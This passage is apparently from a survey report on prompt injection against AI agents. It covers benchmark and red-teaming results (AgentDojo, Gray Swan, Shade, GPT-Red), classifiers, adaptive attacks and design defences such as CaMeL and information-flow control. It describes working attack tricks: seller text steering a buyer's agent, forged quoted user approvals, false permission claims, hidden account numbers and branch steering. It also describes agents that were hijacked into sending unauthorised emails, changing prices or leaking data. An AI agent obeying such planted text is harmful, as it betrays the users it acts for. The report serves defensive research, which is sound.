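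These were real agents in a live system, but the attackers were researchers and the setting was unusually permissive. OpenClaw's security advice is that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to them, but the researchers didn't follow it. They were also looking for individual failures, so the study shows that these attacks are possible but not how common they would be in a more careful deployment.

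### A seller that steers the buyer's agent

The attacker may be a business that the user has good reason to deal with. Suppose Dana asks an agent to recommend a new paper supplier, and one candidate has put instructions for agents on its product page. The agent follows them and recommends that supplier, with arguments based on what it has learned about Dana. It does this without stealing anything or exceeding its permissions.

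Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, October's most direct treatment of the problem. They used three simulated environments built by other researchers. In each, a personal agent running on GPT-5 could read a user's requirements, preferences and past experience, and could propose one of three products or services. The user, played by another language model, made the final choice.

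The seller could write only the text attached to its own product, and it knew nothing about the user. In that text, it told the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it with the user's needs and offer help with next steps. The product's factual description stayed the same. The table gives averages over six user models, each with 144 trials per condition.

| Environment | Agent recommended the product: neutral text | Agent recommended the product: seller's instructions | User chose it: neutral text | User chose it: seller's instructions |
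|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 47.5% | 95.6% | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Part of the rise in PARE came from the seller's text improving the agent's weak explanations. With neutral text, the agent almost never connected the product to the user's private notes, but with the seller's text it nearly always did. ProPerSim's agent already used such information, and the increase there was less than half as large. Still, doubling the choices for one seller's product is a large effect, and in all three environments users sometimes chose that product even when it was worse on public measures of quality and cost.

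The test included only products that met the user's basic requirements. When Wang and colleagues replayed some of the proposals with a configuration that didn't match the user's needs, the simulated user rejected every one, however detailed.

In a smaller test with conversations of up to five exchanges, the seller's goal was to get the user to take on a real burden, such as unpaid work. Full agreement rose from two of the 25 tasks (8%) to six (24%).

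The experiment involved no real buyers or sellers. Wang and colleagues tested no defence and didn't try to get past filters. A fix would be hard to define, because sellers are entitled to promote their products and an agent should consider what they publish. Wang and colleagues draw the line at giving orders, since permission to publish a product description doesn't extend to directing the buyer's agent.

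### Attacks by criminals

Researchers carried out every attack above from EchoLeak onward. The strongest evidence of a real attack still comes from the February 2026 attack on Cline, in which a hostile issue title led to an altered program on thousands of developers' machines.

Chu goes further and cites two other events as confirmation that attackers are actively exploiting agents: an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, and ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability in Claude's browser extension. Neither is good evidence that criminals are using indirect prompt injection, because the spies directed the AI themselves, and a vulnerability shows only that an attack could work.

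The absence of known victims is only modestly reassuring. Microsoft found no sign in its own systems that anyone had used EchoLeak, which is some evidence that nobody did. But the EchoLeak email was written so that Copilot's answer wouldn't mention it, and ShadowLeak's traffic bypassed the victim's own network, so a company might not have noticed either attack.

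## How often attacks succeed, and how far training and filters reduce them

Researchers know of few real attacks, so most of their evidence on success rates comes from tests. A tester gives an agent an ordinary task and hides an instruction in something the agent will read. For the accounts assistant, the task might be to pay this week's invoices, and the hidden instruction might be to pay a stranger's account. The tester records whether the agent finished the user's task and, separately, whether it carried out the hidden instruction. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent carried out the hidden instruction.

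A low attack success rate means little without a score for how well the assistant completes the user's tasks. An assistant that never opened an email would resist every attack but would also fail to pay any invoices. Both scores can also be high, since a hijacked assistant may send money to the attacker and still pay all the real invoices correctly.

### AgentDojo and the experiment of January 2025

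Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, a leading early test of this kind. It gives the agent simulated tools for an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Every scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

In January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of attempts. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the workspace tasks. They tested the attacks on other workspace tasks they had held back, and the best one succeeded in 81% of attempts.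 The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

The model is now two years old, so the 81% success rate is not evidence about current models. But both tests used the same model, so the 11% rate was due more to the old attacks being familiar than to the agent being safe.

CAISI also found that an average success rate can hide the most serious risks. It looked at five tasks an attacker might want an agent to perform, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others. Attackers could easily get an agent to run a malicious script, which is very damaging because the script can enable further attacks.

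### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often just send another email. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
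| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no outcome affects another, but some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1%, for which the formula predicts that 100 attempts in each scenario would succeed at least once in 63% of scenarios. The actual figure would be 43%.

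In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, repeated attempts raised the attack success rate less than they would have if each attempt were independent. The model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With independent attempts, it would have reached 86% after ten. Similarly, when CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have made success almost certain.

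The attempts may also not be independent because the attacker learns from each failure and rewrites the email. The next attempt then has a better chance of succeeding, so the formula underestimates the danger. But a hundred suspicious emails are easier to notice than one, and the company may block the sender.

### Results from late 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs public competitions to hijack agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable ones were not always more robust. Attacks that worked on a robust model often worked on less robust ones, but the reverse was less likely.

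Gray Swan also collects attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a 1 September report on the model's testing, gives results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios that involve coding, calling tools and operating a computer through its screen. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked against several models, but it did not tune them to the models in the table, so they are not adaptive.

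| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models in the same comparison, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a computer, where the rate was 4.1%. In tool use, the setting closest to the accounts assistant's work, its rate was 0.0%.

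OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra in a Gray Swan test, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,810 attacks, and Astra had its safeguards switched on. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against prompt injection, though with other blocking classifiers active, so the results don't give an exact ranking of Astra and Claude.

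A model's score can change because the test changes. The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. The 4.8% figure was reported for a later version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Anthropic also tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against newer ones, so Shade is adapted to the scenarios but not fully adapted to Fable 5.1. For the browser tests, Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

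| Setting for Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without injection safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, newest version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Browser, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

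The coding figure is high partly because the attacker has practised on the same 40 scenarios, which few real attackers could do, so it doesn't measure the chance that a company's coding agent will be hijacked this year. The browser result of 0% might not hold against an attacker who had practised against the safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so all these figures describe the previous version.

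OpenAI's internal tests use GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. In these tests, the average success rate for indirect prompt injection fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against Astra. These rates are shares of attempts in test environments, not probabilities of a breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about the earlier results.

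In another OpenAI test, an agent had a browsing task but could reach only a simulated message board, which contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

None of these tests covers an injection that is stored in an agent's memory and takes effect in a later session. Chu found the same gap in the research literature. Chu's survey includes one attack, MINJA, that planted false memories through ordinary queries with a 98.2% success rate.

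### Training a model to rank its instructions

One defence is to train the model to give each source of text a different level of authority, which OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. The company's standing instructions outrank Dana's request, and text returned by a tool has no authority of its own. The model is trained on examples in which sources conflict, such as when a document includes an order the user never gave, and it learns to follow the source with more authority.

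Astra now resists 99.99% of attempts by a user to override higher-priority instructions. But this test covers direct prompt injection, and the accounts assistant's main problem is indirect injection. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking instructions, because OpenAI trained the same model on attacks.

Training a model to resist injection can have odd side effects. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version trained this way. Each model worked as an email assistant that could send replies. When the user asked only for a summary, some emails contained a false claim that the assistant already had permission to reply.

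| Test | Llama 3.3 | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Sent an unauthorised reply after a false claim of permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Sent an unauthorised reply to a similar email without the claim | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Reported a crude injection when the user had asked for such reports | 89.8% | 54.6% |

Neither SecAlign nor the original model obeyed any of the crude injections in the last test. So in these tests, the training made the assistant less careful about permission and less useful as a lookout, with no gain in return. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign had learned to ignore the typical wording of an attack but not to check who had authorised the action.

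The test was unusually hard in that its standing instructions told the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. This ruled out asking, the safest response to an uncertain claim, and may explain why even the untreated model sent so many replies. SecAlign is also only one training method applied to one open model, so the results don't show that every instruction hierarchy has these drawbacks.

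### Training on attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them. People can't write enough good attacks for this, so OpenAI built GPT-Red.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how an attacker model, GPT-Red, trained together with several defending models. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what would count as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack succeeded. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so refusing the task earned them nothing. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

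GPT-Red's attacks on the older GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios that differed from those in its training, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red also hijacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

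Models trained on GPT-Red's attacks became far more resistant. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a kind of direct injection called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model might do well on GPT-Red's attacks only because it was trained against GPT-Red. Gray Swan's benchmark is a useful check because its attacks come from human competitors. On that benchmark, the success rate of attacks on Astra fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, which suggests that much of the resistance, but not all, carries over to other attackers.

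OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals in GPT-5.6. The main drawback was the computing power needed to train GPT-Red, which was about as much as OpenAI used for some of its largest post-training runs, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate check that labels text as suspicious or safe. An input classifier could examine an invoice before the accounts assistant's model acts on it, and an output classifier could examine the model's reply or the tool call it requests. Anthropic uses both kinds: its "prompt injection probes" inspect the results of tool calls, and another classifier can block dangerous actions.

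How much safeguards help varies widely. In the coding test with the newest version of Shade, the probes cut the success rate of attempts against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% against Sonnet 5. They made no difference to Fable 5.1 in the computer-use test, where only two of 2,800 attempts had succeeded without them. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat.

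Classifiers do worst when an attack looks like ordinary business. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on 8,400 emails, half of which contained a false claim of permission. The two versions rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless email 43% and 59% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. This limitation is partly built into the task, because a sentence permitting the assistant to reply is suspicious only if the user hasn't allowed replies, and Prompt Guard received the email without the user's request.

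False alarms are another drawback. Suppose one supplier email in 10,000 is hostile, and a classifier catches 90% of hostile emails but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 10,000 emails, it will flag about 100 honest ones and probably the hostile one. If Dana has to check every flagged email, she may stop looking carefully before she reaches the attack. Making the classifier less sensitive would save her time but let more attacks through.

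Classifiers can also interfere with one another. Fable 5.1 has one that detects risky requests about hacking and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Coding tasks often trigger it. In the newest Shade test, the classifier sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack recorded against Fable 5.1 was actually on the older model. The hacking safeguard had therefore increased exposure to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on this.

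### When the attacker adapts

The defences above often look best against attacks their designers already know. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers to tailor attacks to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the tailored attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them.

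Anthropic cites that work as a warning about fixed tests, and its own results for the two versions of Shade support the warning. Both versions attacked the same models in the same 40 coding scenarios, without the probes. Gray Swan had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Model, with reasoning switched on | Successful attempts, older Shade | Successful attempts, newer Shade |
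|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.68% of the time with the older attacker and 90.93% with the newer one, although the model had not changed. The increase was larger than in CAISI's experiment nearly two years earlier. Opus 5 seemed much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the newer one, so a buyer relying on the earlier figures would have chosen the model that later did worse.

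An adaptive attack doesn't need strange text or special training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to another, which was working as an email assistant for a user who hadn't authorised any replies. After each failed email, a third model explained why it had failed, and the attacker tried again. The attacker had three independent runs of up to 15 emails for each of 150 scenarios.

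The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the emails the researchers started with. Its most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it below the new one, as in an ordinary email thread. In one case, the assistant correctly rejected the sender's claim that the user had given permission, but accepted it when a later email put the permission in a fake quotation from the user.

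The same emails worked against other models without further changes, with success rates of 63.3% for GPT-5.4 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. All these models are older than those in the September tests, and the assistant was again told not to ask the user before sending. The high rate therefore applies to an assistant that has to judge from the text alone whether it has permission to act.

### Whether injection can be eliminated

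Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that the usual description of prompt injection, as instructions hidden in data, is too narrow. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may flow. An attacker can lie about any of these. The lie may be worded as a statement of fact, such as "the department head has approved this refund", with no instruction for a filter to find. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore genuine approvals.

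Their proof applies to the accounts assistant. Suppose an email from the paper merchant's real mailbox says that Dana's manager has approved a new bank account by phone. This may be true, or an attacker may have taken over the mailbox and invented the approval. The assistant sees the same information in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, p.

- If the approval is false, the assistant wrongly pays with probability p.
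- If the approval is true, the assistant wrongly withholds payment with probability 1 − p.

The two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Better training can't help, because the email doesn't contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

The proof is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. It applies only where an honest situation and an attack look identical to the agent, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't show that such pairs exist in every deployment. The same proof would apply to a human clerk who had only the email. If managers have to record approvals in a system that suppliers can't edit, the assistant can check there to tell the two situations apart. When it can't verify a change of account, the company can tell it to withhold payment, because paying the merchant a few days late is usually much cheaper than paying a thief.

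Some of the ambiguity comes from users rather than attackers. In another of their experiments, a colleague's email asked an assistant to take one action its user had authorised and to send an outsider a message the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Clear instructions take little effort and prevent some mistakes, but they won't stop a forged approval.

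Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed because, as the previous section described, a language model has no firm internal boundary between instructions and data. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The proof about identical evidence concerns a separate problem, since a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still accept a false approval.

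The test results fit this view, though they can't establish that a flaw is permanent. The best evidence against it is that Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests in the newest Shade test without a successful attack. But even if those attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.1%. The requests also weren't a random sample, because the hacking classifier had already sent the rest to Opus 4.8, and those may have included the most dangerous attacks.

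Lowering the success rate of prompt injection can make it much less harmful even if the flaw never disappears, but the benefit depends on the attacker. Suppose the rate drops from 4% to 0.2%. Someone who sends one email to each of 10,000 companies would hijack about 20 assistants instead of 400, which might make the attack unprofitable. But someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts against Dana's company would still have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Against that attacker, it matters more to limit what a single hijacked assistant can do, which is why designs such as CaMeL don't rely on the model resisting the injection.

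## Limiting by design what untrusted text can influence

Suppose a hostile invoice gets past the accounts assistant's training and classifiers, and the model follows its hidden instructions. The harm depends on which tools the model can call, which data it can reach, and how the surrounding software turns its output into actions. The company can decide all three in advance, without predicting the wording of the attack.

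### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining three features in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into collecting private data and sending it to the attacker. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both worked this way, and removing any one feature would have stopped them. The ability to send data out is the hardest to remove, because even an image or a link can carry data. Vendors usually close such leaks in their own products, but they can't protect a user who combines tools from different sources through MCP.

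The accounts assistant has the first two features but barely has the third, because it can't send email or open web pages, and an attacker would struggle to get a supplier list out through payment amounts. It therefore looks fairly safe by this test, but the trifecta covers only data theft, and the attack through the paper merchant's email steals money.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of the following properties in one session:

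- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

If a job needs all three, the company must have a person approve the agent's actions or use another reliable check. The accounts assistant has all three, since a payment changes something. The company could remove any one of them.

| Property removed | What the company changes | Effect on the supplier-email attack |
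|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The assistant reads email only from known suppliers | None, because the attacker is using the merchant's real mailbox |
| Sensitive systems | The assistant works with test data and a dummy payment service | The attack fails, but so does every real payment |
| Changing something | The assistant drafts payments and Dana approves them | The attack fails if Dana notices the account number |

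Only the last option is practical, and it relies on Dana checking the draft carefully. The draft shows the 1,240 euros she expects to pay the paper merchant, so she would have to compare the account number with the one on file. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

The rule applies only within a single session, which leaves a further gap. The assistant might read invoices and take notes in one session, then use those notes to make payments in another. Each session could appear to satisfy the rule unless the company keeps a record that the notes came from email and are still untrustworthy.

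Both rules apply to the agent as a whole, so they treat a payment to an account in the supplier database the same as a payment to an account given in an email. Other designs can treat the two differently, but they restrict the agent in other ways. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who say that their patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

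### Planning before reading

One such design fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Dana asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices, and the model lists the steps: read the supplier email, look up each supplier, schedule each payment. The software then carries out only those steps. Even if the assistant also had a tool for sending email, an invoice couldn't make it forward Dana's letters, because the plan has no step that uses that tool.

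However, something has to read the invoices to find the amounts. If the planning model reads them and can then revise its plan, the attacker has another chance to change it.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead. Ordinary software stores its answer under a name such as `$amount-1`, and the privileged model uses the name without reading the answer.

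*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this proposal. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But an attacker has edited the notes, so the quarantined model returns the attacker's address, and the agent sends the document there. The agent took only the planned steps, and the attacker changed only a value that one step passed to the next.

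### Recording where each value came from

An older technique, information-flow control, deals with this. The software attaches a label to each value and carries the label over to anything it computes from that value. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents at Microsoft. One part of their label records who could have written the value, and the other records who may read it. When the software combines two values, x and y, it also combines their labels:

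writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Dana and the paper merchant may read an invoice, and Dana and her manager may read the department's budget. Then only Dana may read a note that draws on both. The merchant could have written false figures in the invoice, so the software treats the merchant as a possible author of the note.

Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. The policy might require that a payment's account number come only from trusted writers, or that every recipient of an email be permitted to read its contents. The check doesn't depend on whether a text looks hostile, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it.

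### The supplier's email in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan, two models and labels. The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs the program. For Dana's request, the program might be:

```python
for email in read_email(since="2026-11-01"):
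    invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Find the supplier, amount and due date",
        email,
        fields=["supplier", "amount", "due_date"])
    if invoice.due_date <= "2026-12-04":
        record = look_up_supplier(invoice.supplier)
        schedule_payment(
            account=record.bank_account,
            amount=invoice.amount,
            date=invoice.due_date)
```

The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these two labels Sources and Readers. Each policy is a short function that takes the proposed tool call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

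Now suppose that the hacked mailbox sends the invoice for 1,240 euros, with the attacker's account number in white text.

1. The planning model has already written the program from Dana's request and the tool descriptions. It never receives the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as coming from the mailbox.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and, in the worst case, obeys the white text. But it has no tools, and it can return only a supplier, an amount and a due date. The answer has no field for an account number.
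4. The interpreter looks up the paper merchant and gets the real account number from the supplier database.
5. The payment service schedules 1,240 euros to the real merchant.

The attack stops at the third step, before any policy is needed. But the planning model could easily have written a different program. Invoices usually include an account number, so the program might also have used the quarantined model to extract that number and then passed it to `schedule_payment`. In that case, the attacker's number would have the email among its sources, and a policy that accepts account numbers only from the supplier database would deny the payment.

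CaMeL records the origin of every argument, which an ordinary agent can't do. If the company gave the assistant an email tool, the Readers label could stop the assistant from sending one supplier's bank details to another.

Someone still has to write these policies and keep them up to date. If Dana has to decide every case the policies don't settle, she may get into the habit of approving everything. Willison, whose own proposal CaMeL builds on, is enthusiastic about it but considers this burden on users its main weakness.

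### How much work CaMeL still completes

CaMeL's developers reported strong security on AgentDojo with a modest drop in completed tasks. Other researchers have since retested CaMeL and found less favourable results. *SecureClaw* (2026) used all of AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times and compared CaMeL with its policies on and off.

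| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo, *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

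Both teams have built systems that compete with CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have made it fail some tasks. The SecureClaw system itself completed 59 of the 97. The banking percentages also have wide margins of error because they come from only 16 different tasks. Still, with both models, CaMeL lost nearly half of its completed tasks when the policies were switched on.

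The policies prevented little in this test, because only five of 622 attacks succeeded without them. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so the fixed plan was usually enough to stop the attack. Policies matter mainly for the other 47, where the attacker could reach the goal through a step already in the plan.

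A real attacker could concentrate on those cases. All the attacks in the table came from AgentDojo's standard set, so the zeros are little evidence that CaMeL would stop an attacker who has studied it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a preliminary study, tested a different defence with adaptive attacks and left CaMeL for future work. The case for CaMeL depends more on the argument that untrusted text can't reach the planner than on these scores.

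CaMeL also needs more computing than an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. A smaller, cheaper model can do the quarantined reading, which avoids some of the extra computing.

The loss of completed tasks seems to shrink as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrating agent shares among four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the planning model writes code to process output it hasn't seen. They ran CaMeL without policies, so their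 results don't show whether stronger models would recover the tasks that policies block.

### When the next step depends on the text

Most of CaMeL's task failures in that study happened because the planning model finalized its program too early. Only a tool's output revealed that the task needed another step, and by then the program could not be changed.

Costa and colleagues define this limit in terms of data independence. A task is data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would work whatever the data is. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, provided the software can pass them along unread. Completing everything on today's to-do list isn't, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. Finding out why a supplier says it was paid twice isn't either, because an old email might point to a cancelled order that nobody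 knew to look up.

Few of AgentDojo's tasks are like this. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, counted six out of 97 that require the agent to change its plan. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all do. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in first, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring every instruction it reads. These are the results with GPT-4o:

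| Defence | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It doesn't | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixed program and labels | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Tool permissions that change during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Initial plan, with a validator that can allow departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning, so this doesn't mean CaMeL would fail to pay ordinary invoices. Its perfect security score means little here, because an agent that never acts would get the same score. DRIFT completed more than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent and blocked nearly all the attacks, although the attacks were simple.

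Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, also lets the planning model keep planning during the task. After each tool call, the planning model receives any output that is as trustworthy as what it has already read, and the software hides the rest behind variable names. The planning model can send a question about a hidden value to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed more tasks than a basic agent, 8% more when both used GPT-4o and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

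Untrusted text can still do harm when it can influence only a single yes-or-no answer. If the question is whether Dana's manager has approved a payment, the attacker needs only a false "yes".

The other approach keeps the fixed plan but makes it longer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost any click can have an unexpected result. The plan therefore has to cover pop-ups, missing buttons and failed clicks in advance. Plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on a standard set of computer tasks.

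The plan's many branches give an attacker more to choose from. In one attack by Foerster and colleagues, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the quarantined model reported the fake one's position, and the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's website. The researchers call this branch steering. Policies offer little help because `click` has no fixed meaning to check, whereas `schedule_payment` always moves money. The researchers suggest comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code or asking a second model, but they also developed attacks that exploit each check's weaknesses.

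### Passing text between protected agents

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents give one another work. Suppose the accounts assistant writes to its invoice checker, "Compare these bank details with our records," and pastes in text from the invoice. Although the assistant's planning model has never read that text, the checker treats the whole message as a request from its user, so the checker's planning model reads the text and may follow instructions in it.

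Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all ran CaMeL. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first agent got the applicants' details from a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary in its request to a notification agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents followed their plans exactly, but the notification agent wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

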